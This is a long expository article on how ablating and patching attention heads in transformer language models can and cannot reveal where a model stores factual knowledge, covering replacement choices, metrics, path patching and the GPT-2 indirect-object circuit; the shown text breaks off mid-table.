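# What ablating and patching attention can and cannot show about a language model's knowledge

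## What attention does in a language model, and what finding knowledge there would mean

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Almost all current ones are transformers, in which attention layers move information from earlier words to later ones. To learn how such a network arrives at an answer, researchers can switch off part of an attention layer while the network runs (ablation), or replace that part's output with the output it gave on some other text (activation patching). If the answer changes, the altered part had something to do with it. It is much less clear what else follows, particularly about what the model knows and where it stores that knowledge.

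Suppose a model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", but continues with something else when a researcher switches off one attention head, a small unit inside an attention layer. The head may have stored the fact, but the result could be the same if the head only fetched the fact from elsewhere in the network. It could also be the same if the head had nothing to do with Paris or towers and only maintained something that later layers depend on, such as the overall scale of the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the problem with a similar prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The network's internal state at that point reflects the landmark, but also that the sentence is English and that it states a location, and an ablation does damage if the part removed matters for any of these.

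### The parts of a transformer

A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces the fragments with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token, and its layers revise these vectors based on the surrounding text. The vector for "bat" may begin with features of both sport and animals and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier.

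The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a channel through which the layers communicate. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. What one layer adds remains available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. The model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers at each position. A single attention head works in a much smaller space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions.

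After each attention layer comes an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which transforms the vector at each position separately. In the Eiffel Tower example, the model has to produce "Paris" at the word "of", several tokens after the tower's name. Wherever the model stores what it knows about the tower, information must move from the name to the end of the prompt, and only attention can move it. Some attention ablations should therefore destroy the answer even in a model that stores all its facts in MLP layers.

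Elhage and colleagues write what a head adds at position *i* as follows:

output at *i* = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the residual stream at an earlier position *j* (or at *i* itself). The matrix W_V compresses it into a short value vector, and W_O expands the result to the full width of the stream. Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight, a number between 0 and 1, and the weights for a given *i* add up to 1. The head computes these weights by taking the dot product of a query derived from position *i* with a key derived from each source position, then normalising the results. If a head at "of" gives a weight of 0.8 to "Tower" and 0.2 to the first token of the prompt, it adds 0.8 times the transformed "Tower" vector and 0.2 times the transformed first-token vector.

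The attention pattern A determines which source a head reads from, and the value-output path W_O W_V determines what the head writes from that source. Elhage and colleagues stress that these operations are separable, and they found errors in one-layer models that result from this separation. For example, a head that attends to "keep" can raise the score of "mind" after "in" and of "bay" after "at", which helps the model predict "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". But what the head writes depends only on "keep", so it also raises the scores of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". In deeper models, the two operations are independent only within a single head. What an early head writes enters the residual stream, from which later heads compute their queries and keys, so it can change where they attend. Elhage and colleagues analyze toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, but the equation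 also applies to heads in large models.

The equation also makes the two explanations for the missing "Paris" more precise. If the head stores the fact, W_O W_V turns a vector about the Eiffel Tower that contains nothing about Paris into one that favours "Paris". If the head fetches the fact, an earlier layer has already put Paris into xⱼ, and W_O W_V passes it on. The head's output could be identical in both cases, so we can't tell them apart by removing it.

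### Measuring the answer

At the end of the network, a matrix converts the residual stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The logits at the last position determine the next token.

Suppose the intact model gives "Paris" a logit of 15 and "Rome" a logit of 12. The logit difference is 3, which makes "Paris" about 20 times as probable as "Rome" (e³ ≈ 20). Turning off one head changes the logits to 13 and 12.5. The difference falls to 0.5, but "Paris" still has the higher logit, so counting only correct answers would miss the effect. Another head raises the logit of every city name by 2. Removing it gives 13 and 10, so the difference stays at 3. Logit difference is therefore useful for studying how the model chooses between cities, but not how it comes to name a city at all.

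Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than any other measure, mainly because it suits the network's additive design. A component that adds to the residual stream adds a roughly fixed amount to the logit difference, whatever the other components do. Its effect on probability depends heavily on what the logit difference was before. If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only candidates, adding 2 to the logit difference would raise the probability of "Paris" from 50 to 88 percent when their logits start equal, but only from 98.2 to 99.8 percent when "Paris" already leads by 4.

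They also point out a weakness of this measure, which is that the logit difference can rise because the wrong answer's score fell, even if the right answer's score did not rise. For example, if a model scores "Paris", the right answer, at 10 and "Rome" at 14, and an ablation does such general damage that both fall to 8, the difference goes from −4 to 0. This looks like an improvement, although the score for "Paris" has fallen. They advise checking the individual scores as well.

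### Why observation is not enough

Interventions are laborious and sometimes crude, whereas attention patterns can be inspected directly. For some years many researchers treated these patterns as explanations, assuming that the tokens with the largest weights were the ones that mattered. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) showed that very different attention distributions could yield equivalent predictions. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) altered the weights in trained text classifiers and concluded that attention is only a noisy predictor of importance. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) recounts the debate that followed, which produced a useful distinction between plausible explanations, which look right to people, and faithful ones, which correctly predict what an intervention will do.

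The head equation shows part of the reason for the mismatch. The weight multiplies a vector, so if the vector is short enough, the product is small even when the weight is large. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found that heads in BERT, an early transformer, gave large weights to separator tokens but drew very little from them because those tokens had short vectors. Heads in current models treat the first token of the text similarly. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, ranked tokens by four measures in four models of seven to eight billion parameters. They then deleted the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens and recorded how much worse the models predicted text. Raw attention weight was the worst of the four measures at identifying which tokens mattered to the predictions.

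The same paper contains a real example of upkeep. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the first token's value vector across most layers of Llama-3.1-8B, predictions got steadily worse, even though that token contributes almost no meaning. Their explanation is that the first token attracts a great deal of attention, and its value vector points against those of the other tokens, which cancels the drift that many tiny attention weights would otherwise add up to. If that is right, a researcher could damage a model's answers by removing a contribution that contains no facts.

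Other researchers study activations, the numbers inside the network on a given input, rather than the attention pattern. They save activations from many texts and, without changing the language model, train a simple classifier called a linear probe to predict some property from them, such as whether a statement is true. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that a linear probe can miss information, because a vector can contain it in a form that no linear classifier can extract. A probe can also succeed by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts that researchers introduced control tasks with random labels to catch this. Even a probe that passes them shows only that the information is available. To find out whether the model uses it, Elazar and colleagues removed the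 directions their probe had found and measured how much the model's performance fell.

Information can be available in a model's activations even when the model makes almost no use of it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny transformers, with two layers of one head each, on strings of nested brackets, in which every closing bracket must match the most recent open one. A probe could estimate nesting depth from the residual stream, but deleting the directions the probe used did not reduce the models' accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention to the one matching bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking attention to a random position cut it by about one point. Further interventions suggested that the heads do use depth and distance when they compute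 where to attend, so calling this information unused would be slightly too strong.

The result is less stark in a larger model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the model's activations into thousands of features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Some features ranked high both in the probe's weights and in their influence on the model's true-or-false output. Ablating 16 to 54 of these shared features flipped 13 to 27 percent of the answers. Ablating features that only the probe relied on flipped 6 percent, and ablating random ones flipped 1 percent. When the researchers selected features on half the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12 percent against 8.5. A larger effect from the shared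 features is unsurprising, since they were chosen partly for their influence on the output. Still, the probe's weights alone were not enough to identify the influential features.

The reverse mismatch also occurs. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies transformers that count objects in images and reports middle-layer activations that strongly affected the predicted count, although a probe could barely read the count from them. A failed probe therefore does not prove that a component is irrelevant.

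### What would count as knowledge

Interventions show whether a component affects an output. Whether the output shows knowledge is a separate question, and the field has no agreed answer. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) criticizes technical work for attributing knowledge of facts to models with little thought about what that requires, but a working distinction is enough for interpreting experiments.

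A model may have learned a fact in training and stored it in its weights, or it may find the information in the prompt. *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models* (2024) calls these parametric and contextual knowledge. The model has to use its weights to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", but it can complete "Anna's office is in Paris. Anna works in the city of" by copying from the prompt. The two sources can compete, and *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) identifies some heads that favour the memorised answer and others that favour the one in the prompt. Altering such a head can change which answer the model gives without changing the information in either source.

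Encoding a fact is different from being able to express it, and *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) defines the difference by behaviour. A model encodes a fact if it can reproduce it in at least one context like those it saw in training, such as a Wikipedia passage cut off just before the answer. It knows the fact only if it can answer all four questions about it, two in each direction (for example, which city the tower is in and which tower is in that city). In both cases it must be right more than half the time. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98 percent of 2,150 facts but could not recall 25 to 33 percent without intermediate reasoning.

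*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's knowledge of a fact by pairing correct answers with plausible wrong ones and taking the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. For the triple (France, capital, Paris), one such pair is "Paris" and "London". The score can be external, from the probabilities the model assigns to its output, or internal, from a probe, which is a classifier trained on the model's activations. In three open-weight models of seven to nine billion parameters, internal scores exceeded external ones by 40 percent on average, ranging from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. Because the internal score comes from a probe, it shows that the activations separate right answers from wrong ones when someone supplies the candidates, but it does not show whether the model uses that separation when it answers.

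Under any of these definitions, a model's failure to give the right answer to one prompt is weak evidence about its weights. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) makes this point about intact models, where the right answer may only have too low a probability to appear in the output. The point is stronger after an ablation, which leaves every weight outside the head unchanged. Before claiming that the head stored "Paris", a researcher should at least try other phrasings and the truncated Wikipedia passage with the head still switched off.

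## Ablating attention: what is removed and what is put in its place

Every ablation requires choosing which part of the attention computation to remove and what later layers should read in its place. There is always a replacement, because the next layer still reads the residual stream, and even a vector of zeros is an input that affects what that layer computes. Either choice can change the result enough to change the conclusion.

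### What can be removed

The largest unit is a whole attention layer. Without its output, no information moves between positions at that depth, but the residual stream still carries the output of earlier layers, and the MLP layers run as usual. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) tested how late in GPT-2-XL the predictions still depend on the last position receiving information from earlier positions. They replaced the outputs of all attention layers after a given depth with constants at the last position. When the replacement started at about layer 35 of 48 or later, the model's predictions hardly changed, so the last position had already received nearly all the information it needed from earlier positions.

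A researcher can also ablate one head and leave the others in its layer running. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads that much of this research uses, each head produces 64 numbers at a position. The layer joins the twelve sets into a list of 768, multiplies it by the output matrix W_O and adds the result to the residual stream. To ablate a head, a researcher has to overwrite its 64 numbers before the multiplication, because afterward each number mixes contributions from all twelve heads. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that overwrote 64 numbers after the multiplication. Huang ran both versions on a task that required copying a word from earlier in the prompt. Across the 144 heads, the damage measured by one version was almost uncorrelated with the damage measured by the other (r = 0.057), and their lists of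 the five most important heads had no head in common.

A head runs at every position, so we can ablate it at just one. Ablating a head only at "of" in the Eiffel Tower prompt tests what it contributes to the final step and leaves what it does at "Tower" unchanged. Choosing positions as well as heads greatly increases the number of candidates to search. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, wanted to extend a known set of heads in GPT-2 small and had 3,574 further combinations of head and position to consider.

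Another option is to replace only the attention pattern, either with equal weights for all positions or with the head's average weights over many texts. The head still produces output through its value-output path, but its attention weights no longer depend on the content of the current text. A head that gave "Tower" a weight of 0.8 in a ten-token prompt would give it 0.1 under a uniform pattern. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) applies this to Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in cells rather than on language. Neither making the patterns of the five or ten top-ranked heads uniform nor zeroing the outputs of one or three MLP layers affected how well the model predicted the results of disturbing a gene. The paper concludes that no small set of heads is likely to hold the relevant signal.

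The smallest unit to ablate is a single attention edge, the link that carries information from one position to another. Attention knockout sets the raw score for that link to minus infinity before the softmax. The softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so the blocked source gets a weight of exactly zero and the other weights grow until they again add up to 1. If a head's weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, blocking the largest turns the others into 0.6 and 0.4. Knockout therefore replaces the blocked source's contribution with more from the remaining sources, in this example twice as much.

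Even if "of" can't attend to "Tower" in one head, information from "Tower" can still reach it through other heads, in the same layer or in others. The word "is" can also pick up that information and pass it on to "of". Researchers therefore usually block an edge in all the heads of several consecutive layers, as they do when they trace how stored facts reach the end of a prompt.

"Edge" has another meaning in research on circuits, which are subsets of a model's components that supposedly suffice for a task. There it means a connection between two components, such as a head in layer 3 and a head in layer 7. Ablating an edge changes what the later head receives from the earlier one, while all other components still receive the earlier head's real output. Removing connections can have a very different effect from removing components. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that models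 with at least 410 million parameters kept 35 to 90 percent accuracy when zeros replaced the outputs of whole components, but at most 0.5 percent when zeros replaced individual connections.

### What to put in its place

Let h(x) be the output of a head on text x, and let M(x, a) be the model's prediction on x when the value a replaces h(x). M(x) is the prediction of the intact model. Four replacements are common:

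- Zero ablation: a = 0.
- Mean ablation: a = E[h(X)], the head's average output over a reference set of texts X.
- Resample ablation: a = h(X′), the head's output on another text X′ drawn at random.
- Optimal ablation: a = a\*, the constant that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))], where L measures how far the ablated model's prediction is from the intact model's.

No formula gives a\* directly, so Li and Janson, who proposed optimal ablation, start from the mean and improve it with gradient descent.

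García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, point out that zero-ablating a head is equivalent to deleting it from the model, because every component adds its output to the residual stream. Mean ablation is equivalent to replacing the head with a fixed vector. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value because later layers learned their weights with the head present, and nothing in training makes zero neutral.

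Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, split an attention head's output into two parts, h(x) = μ + δ(x), where μ is the average output and δ(x) is the deviation from it on text x. Mean ablation removes only δ(x), while zero ablation removes both parts.

Suppose a head writes a single number, 5 + s, where s is +1 when the text supports answer A and −1 when it supports answer B. Later layers subtract 5 and double the result to get the logit difference between A and B, which is +2 or −2 in the intact model. Mean ablation writes 5, so the logit difference is 0 and the model has no preference. Zero ablation writes 0, so the logit difference is 2 × (0 − 5) = −10. Zero ablation therefore pushes the model toward B five times as strongly as the head could on any real text, instead of just removing the head's evidence.

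The table shows what happens on a text with s = +1. It also gives the average loss when both values of s are equally common and A and B are the only possible answers. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another.

| Replacement | Head writes | Logit difference when s = +1 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 6 | +2 | 0 |
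| Zero | 0 | −10 | 4.63 |
| Mean | 5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Resample | 6 or 4 | +2 or −2 | 0.76 |
| Optimal | 5 | 0 | 0.33 |

On texts with s = −1, zero ablation moves the logit difference from −2 to −10, so the model becomes more confident in the right answer even though the head no longer supplies any information. An improvement after an ablation can therefore result simply from the value used to replace the head's output.

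Mean ablation works well here partly because of how the example is built. The head never writes 5, and if later layers treated 5 as a third signal, the mean would distort their output too. The mean and the optimal constant also coincide only because the two cases are equally common. If s were +1 in 90 percent of texts, the mean would be 5.8 and the optimal constant about 5.7. With either constant, the ablated model would always answer A and be right 90 percent of the time, even though the head would give it no information about the current text. Accuracy after an ablation therefore has to be compared with the accuracy of a constant guess.

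### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson separate two sources of the damage that an ablation causes. The first is deletion, in which the model loses the information that the head's output contained about this particular text. The second, which they call spoofing, comes from the replacement value, which can also carry information. This value may cause later layers to compute as if the text were different, as resampling does in the example when it writes 4 in place of 6. Or it may conflict with the other components' outputs and put later layers in a state that never occurred in training, which can make their outputs incoherent.

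Only the loss from deletion measures how much the model depends on the head's information. In the example, that loss is 0.33. The remaining loss, 4.30 under zero ablation and 0.43 under resampling, comes from spoofing.

The case for optimal ablation rests on a short proof. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all replace the head's output with a value that is independent of the current text, so each removes all the information the output carried about that text. For any fixed value a, let g(a) be the average loss over texts when the head's output is a. A method that draws its values at random has an expected loss equal to the average of g(a) over those draws, which cannot be lower than the minimum of g. Optimal ablation uses the constant that minimizes g, so no method that removes all dependence on the text can do less damage. Any extra damage from another such method must be spoofing,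 because the optimal constant carries no more information about the text than that method's values do.

The proof does not cover methods whose replacement still depends on the text, such as adding random noise to the head's real output or counterfactual ablation. Counterfactual ablation is a form of activation patching that takes the value from a near-copy of the prompt, for instance one with different names.

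To see how much spoofing occurs in practice, Li and Janson used indirect object identification, a much-studied task in which GPT-2 small has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". They ablated each attention head and MLP layer in turn. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11 percent of the loss under zero ablation, 18 percent of that under resampling and 33 percent of that under mean ablation. So for a typical component on this task, most of the damage the older methods measured came from the replacement value. The methods also ranked the components differently. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.91 for optimal ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

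Even the smallest possible loss does not measure the effect of deletion alone. Li and Janson acknowledge that if a head always conveys strong and exact information, any constant may send a false signal to later layers to some extent. They also acknowledge that a constant trained to keep the loss low may activate mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, since dormant mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. That argument is not very reassuring, because GPT-2 small has dormant backup heads for the task they studied, which take over when the main heads are missing.

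### What later work has made of the choice

Optimal ablation has not become the standard. In *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that optimal and mean ablation led to circuits of similar quality and that counterfactual ablation led to better ones. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the distance between the circuit's behaviour and the model's, where 0 is a perfect match, was 0.03 with counterfactual values, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants. The comparison is not quite fair to optimal ablation, for two reasons. The benchmark also uses counterfactual values to evaluate the circuits, which favours circuits found that way. And to save computation, Mueller and colleagues trained the constants separately from the choice of components, while Li and Janson had trained them together. Mueller and colleagues also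 report that optimal ablation becomes impractically slow as models grow.

A circuit with low loss can also fail to reproduce the model's errors. Zhang and colleagues tested the best-known circuit for indirect object identification, 26 heads that earlier researchers had selected by hand. They ablated all the other heads and checked whether the circuit gave the same answers as GPT-2 small. With optimal constants, it did so on practically every prompt the model got right, but on only 10 percent of those it got wrong. With resampled values, it matched 91 percent of the model's right answers and 41 percent of its errors. An optimal constant can apparently preserve the right answer while removing whatever led the model to a wrong one. The pattern was weaker for some circuits that algorithms had found, one of which reproduced 44 percent of the errors under optimal ablation and 51 percent under resampling.

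The choice matters just as much among methods that need less computation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-evaluates the same hand-selected circuit, which originally recovered 87 percent of the model's logit difference. Resampling gave consistently lower scores than mean ablation. Removing connections at specific token positions best matches the original hypothesis about how the circuit works. When the evaluation did this, the median score rose well above 100 percent, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

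*Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports an even larger spread for circuits that predict the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. The circuits were built with values from corrupted prompts. Under mean ablation, those in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while the one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. Changing the ablation method can also make a finding disappear. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that circuits had a small advantage on the type of input they were extracted from. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resampling but in none under mean ablation, and it reversed in two models under zero ablation. The paper attributes the advantage to the resampled values, not to real specialisation.

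Mean ablation also requires choosing which texts to average over. This is easy when all prompts follow one template, because researchers can then average separately at each position. Park and colleagues studied long solutions to mathematics problems, where position 200 may fall in the middle of a calculation in one text and in the conclusion of another. In a pilot with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, mean ablation lowered the score on a mathematics competition from about 60 to about 50, both for the five heads they suspected of supporting reasoning and for five comparison heads. They used zero ablation instead, and they interpret a large drop only as evidence that the model depends on the heads when they are removed completely. Even that interpretation requires care because, as in the 5 + s example, the model may depend only on the constant part of what those heads write.

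### Early pruning results, and why "no loss" does not mean "no role"

Two papers from May 2019 made head ablation popular, and both switched heads off by multiplying their outputs by zero. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) removed heads from trained models without retraining. In an English-to-French translation model, it removed, one at a time, the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. Only 8 removals made a statistically significant difference to translation quality, and half of those improved it. A single head was enough in most layers, but there were exceptions. The full model scored 36 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Keeping only the best head in the last layer through which the output side reads the source sentence lowered that score by more than 13 points.

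Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed 38 of 48 encoder heads from an English-to-Russian model and lost only 0.15 BLEU. The last heads removed mostly had a recognisable function, such as attending to the neighbouring word or to a verb's object. Unlike in Michel and colleagues' experiment, the encoder kept training while heads were being removed, so the surviving heads could take over work from the lost ones. The result therefore shows how few heads the model can work with after further training, which may be fewer than it used before.

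Many heads were dispensable only as long as others remained, so many readers were wrong to conclude from these results that most heads do nothing. Michel and colleagues found that 88 of the translation model's 96 encoder heads made no significant difference when removed singly, but they could remove only about 20 percent of all the model's heads together before quality fell sharply. For BERT the figure was about 40 percent. In the simplest case, described by Kadem and Zheng, two heads do the same job, so removing either one has little effect and removing both has a large one.

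Backup heads are an extreme form of this, since they contribute little until another head fails. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests whether ablation can find the backup heads for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by the damage from removing each one alone scored between 0.60 and 0.75 across the four replacement values tested, so a better replacement value does not solve this problem. A ranking that accounts for joint ablations scored at least 0.94 with all four values. Compensation by later layers can also make the effect of removing more components unpredictable. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) removed components in order of importance and found that, for 11 to 28 percent of predictions, removing one more component could bring back the original prediction after earlier removals had changed it.

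Accuracy can also miss a loss, as in the earlier example of "Paris" and "Rome". GPT-2 small got 99.5 percent of the prompts right on Huang's copying task. Removing one of the five most important heads cut the probability of the right word by about a third on average, but such a drop need not change accuracy. On simple addition the model scored 0 percent before any ablation, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. Averaging can also hide effects, because a head that helps on some texts and hurts on others can have an average effect near zero. Michel and colleagues found it crucial to take absolute values before averaging when they estimated the importance of heads.

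A head may also matter only for texts that the test does not include. Michel and colleagues found that the effects of removing heads correlated at above 0.5 between two sets of test data, which is some evidence that important heads are important generally. But Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found that the effect of ablating a head on strings like those in training was only weakly correlated with its effect on a new kind of string. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets, using strings that either of two rules would classify correctly: equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or correct nesting. The new strings were ones for which the two rules gave different answers.

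Mean ablation cannot detect a head that always writes the same output. If the head in the example always wrote 5, replacing its output with the mean would change nothing. Later layers would still depend on that 5, and zero ablation would still produce a logit difference of −10. Together, the two results would show that the head supplies a constant the model needs, but no information that distinguishes one text from another.

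## Activation patching: restoring a behaviour and breaking it

In activation patching, the researcher replaces a head's output on one text with its output on a second text, chosen to differ from the first in some particular respect. The experiment then tests how the model handles that difference.

A basic experiment has four steps:

1. Choose two prompts that match position by position, for instance "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of". By convention the first is the clean prompt and the second the corrupted prompt, although there is nothing wrong with the second.
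2. Run the model on both prompts and store the activations.
3. Run the model on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation, such as a head's output at "of", with the stored activation from the clean run. Later layers compute their outputs from the altered residual stream.
4. Measure how far the answer has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeat for every component of interest.

To compare results across prompts, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the change in logit difference (LD) by the gap between the two unpatched runs:

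recovery = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

Suppose the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" is 3 on the Eiffel prompt and −5 on the Colosseum prompt. If patching one head raises the −5 to −1, the recovery is (−1 + 5) / (3 + 5) = 0.5. The patch has closed half the gap, although the model still answers "Rome". The score usually lies between 0 and 1, but it is negative if the patch shifts the difference further towards "Rome", and above 1 if the patched run favours "Paris" more than the clean run does.

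The second prompt determines what the experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda pair "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can locate components that respond to which leader is named, but not whatever makes the model answer with a country, because that part does the same thing in both runs. Finding it would require a second prompt that calls for a different kind of answer.

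### Denoising and noising

Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run and tests whether the behaviour comes back. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run and tests whether the behaviour breaks. The two can give different results for the same head. Suppose the head's output from the Colosseum run lowers the logit difference on the Eiffel prompt from 3 to 1. Noising has then removed a quarter of the gap of 8, while denoising restored half of it.

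Heimersheim and Nanda explain such mismatches with logic gates. Suppose two heads feed a later component that is either on or off. The component needs clean input from both heads to turn on if it acts as an AND gate, but from only one if it acts as an OR gate.

| First head | Second head | AND gate | OR gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| corrupted | corrupted | 0 | 0 |
| clean | corrupted | 0 | 1 |
| corrupted | clean | 0 | 1 |
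| clean | clean | 1 | 1 |

Denoising starts from the top row, where both heads are corrupted. Making one head clean turns the OR gate on but leaves the AND gate off, so both heads of the AND gate look irrelevant. Noising starts from the bottom row, where both heads are clean. Corrupting one head turns the AND gate off but leaves the OR gate on, so both heads of the OR gate look irrelevant.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a toy circuit that adds the outputs of an AND gate and an OR gate. Heads A1 and A2 feed the AND gate, and heads A3 and A4 feed the OR gate. The total is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

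| Head patched | Rise from 0 when denoised | Fall from 2 when noised |
|---|---|---|
| A1 or A2 | 0 | 1 |
| A3 or A4 | 1 | 0 |

Denoising ranks A3 and A4 first, and noising ranks them last. Most automated methods for finding circuits use noising, so they tend to miss heads that have a substitute. Chen and colleagues propose running both. They classify a connection as part of an AND gate if only noising finds it, as part of an OR gate if only denoising does, and as additive if both do. When they tried this on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, while the AND gates typically joined heads with different functions. If one method keeps many more connections than the other, some additive connections are misclassified.

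Denoising is usually said to test whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising whether it is necessary to maintain it, but both terms need qualifying. A patched activation is sufficient only in combination with everything the two prompts share, and it carries the results of the earlier computation that produced it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a later neuron recognises the combination. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize", but only because the stored activation already includes the head's effect. Noising shows that the head is necessary too.

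Necessity is conditional too, because neither head of an OR gate is necessary while the other works. Noising a head can also give a different result from ablating it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, in a simplified setting, that the effect of patching a component depends on how much its output differs between the two prompts, that the effect of ablating it depends on how large the output is on one of them, and that neither effect limits the other. If a head outputs 10 on one prompt and 9 on the other, patching changes its output by 1, while zero ablation changes it by 9 or 10.

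### Path patching

Ordinary patching measures a total effect, since all later layers respond to the change. It can't distinguish a head that affects the answer directly from one that works through another head. Path patching can, because it changes what one component receives from another and leaves the rest of the model's inputs alone. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced the method. To test the route from head A to a later head B, they proceed as follows:

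1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a second prompt, and store the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with A's output from the second prompt. Hold every other head at its original output, so that no other head can pass the change on. Record the input that B would now receive.
3. Run the original prompt once more with A intact, but give B the recorded input. Let everything after B respond as usual, and measure the logit difference.

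A researcher can restrict the change to B's queries, keys or values, which shows whether A influences where B attends or what B writes. If the recorded input is the residual stream at the end of the model, the procedure measures the part of A's effect on the answer that doesn't pass through other heads. Wang and colleagues call this a direct effect, though they let the MLP layers respond, so it includes slightly more than what A itself adds to the score.

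Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes. Consider a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, whose output is x + f₀(x) + f₁(x + f₀(x)). The input x appears four times, once for each route to the output, so they number the copies:

output = x₀ + f₀(x₁) + f₁(x₂ + f₀(x₃))

Someone who thinks the second layer doesn't use the first layer's output can test this by replacing x₃ with another text and leaving the other three copies unchanged. If the claim is right, the model's output should stay the same.

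Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this method to test a popular account of induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence. Suppose "Nathan" consists of the tokens "N" and "athan" and a text mentions him twice. On this account, an early head records at "athan" that the previous token was "N". When "N" appears again, the induction head looks for a position with that record, attends to "athan" and raises its score as the next token. In a two-layer model without MLPs, the routes in this account explained only 28 percent of the induction heads' effect on the model's loss. Adding routes through first-layer heads that attend to their own position raised the figure to 49 percent. The researchers stress that such results hold only for the chosen data, in this case ordinary web text. The same account may well explain more of the effect on neat repeated sequences.

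### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues developed path patching to find out how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Across 100,000 such prompts, the model scored the correct name above the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The corrupted prompts had the same wording but three unrelated names, so no name was repeated.

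They worked backward from the output, looking first for heads that affected the answer directly, then for heads that affected those heads, and so on. They found a circuit of 26 heads of seven types. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Type | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
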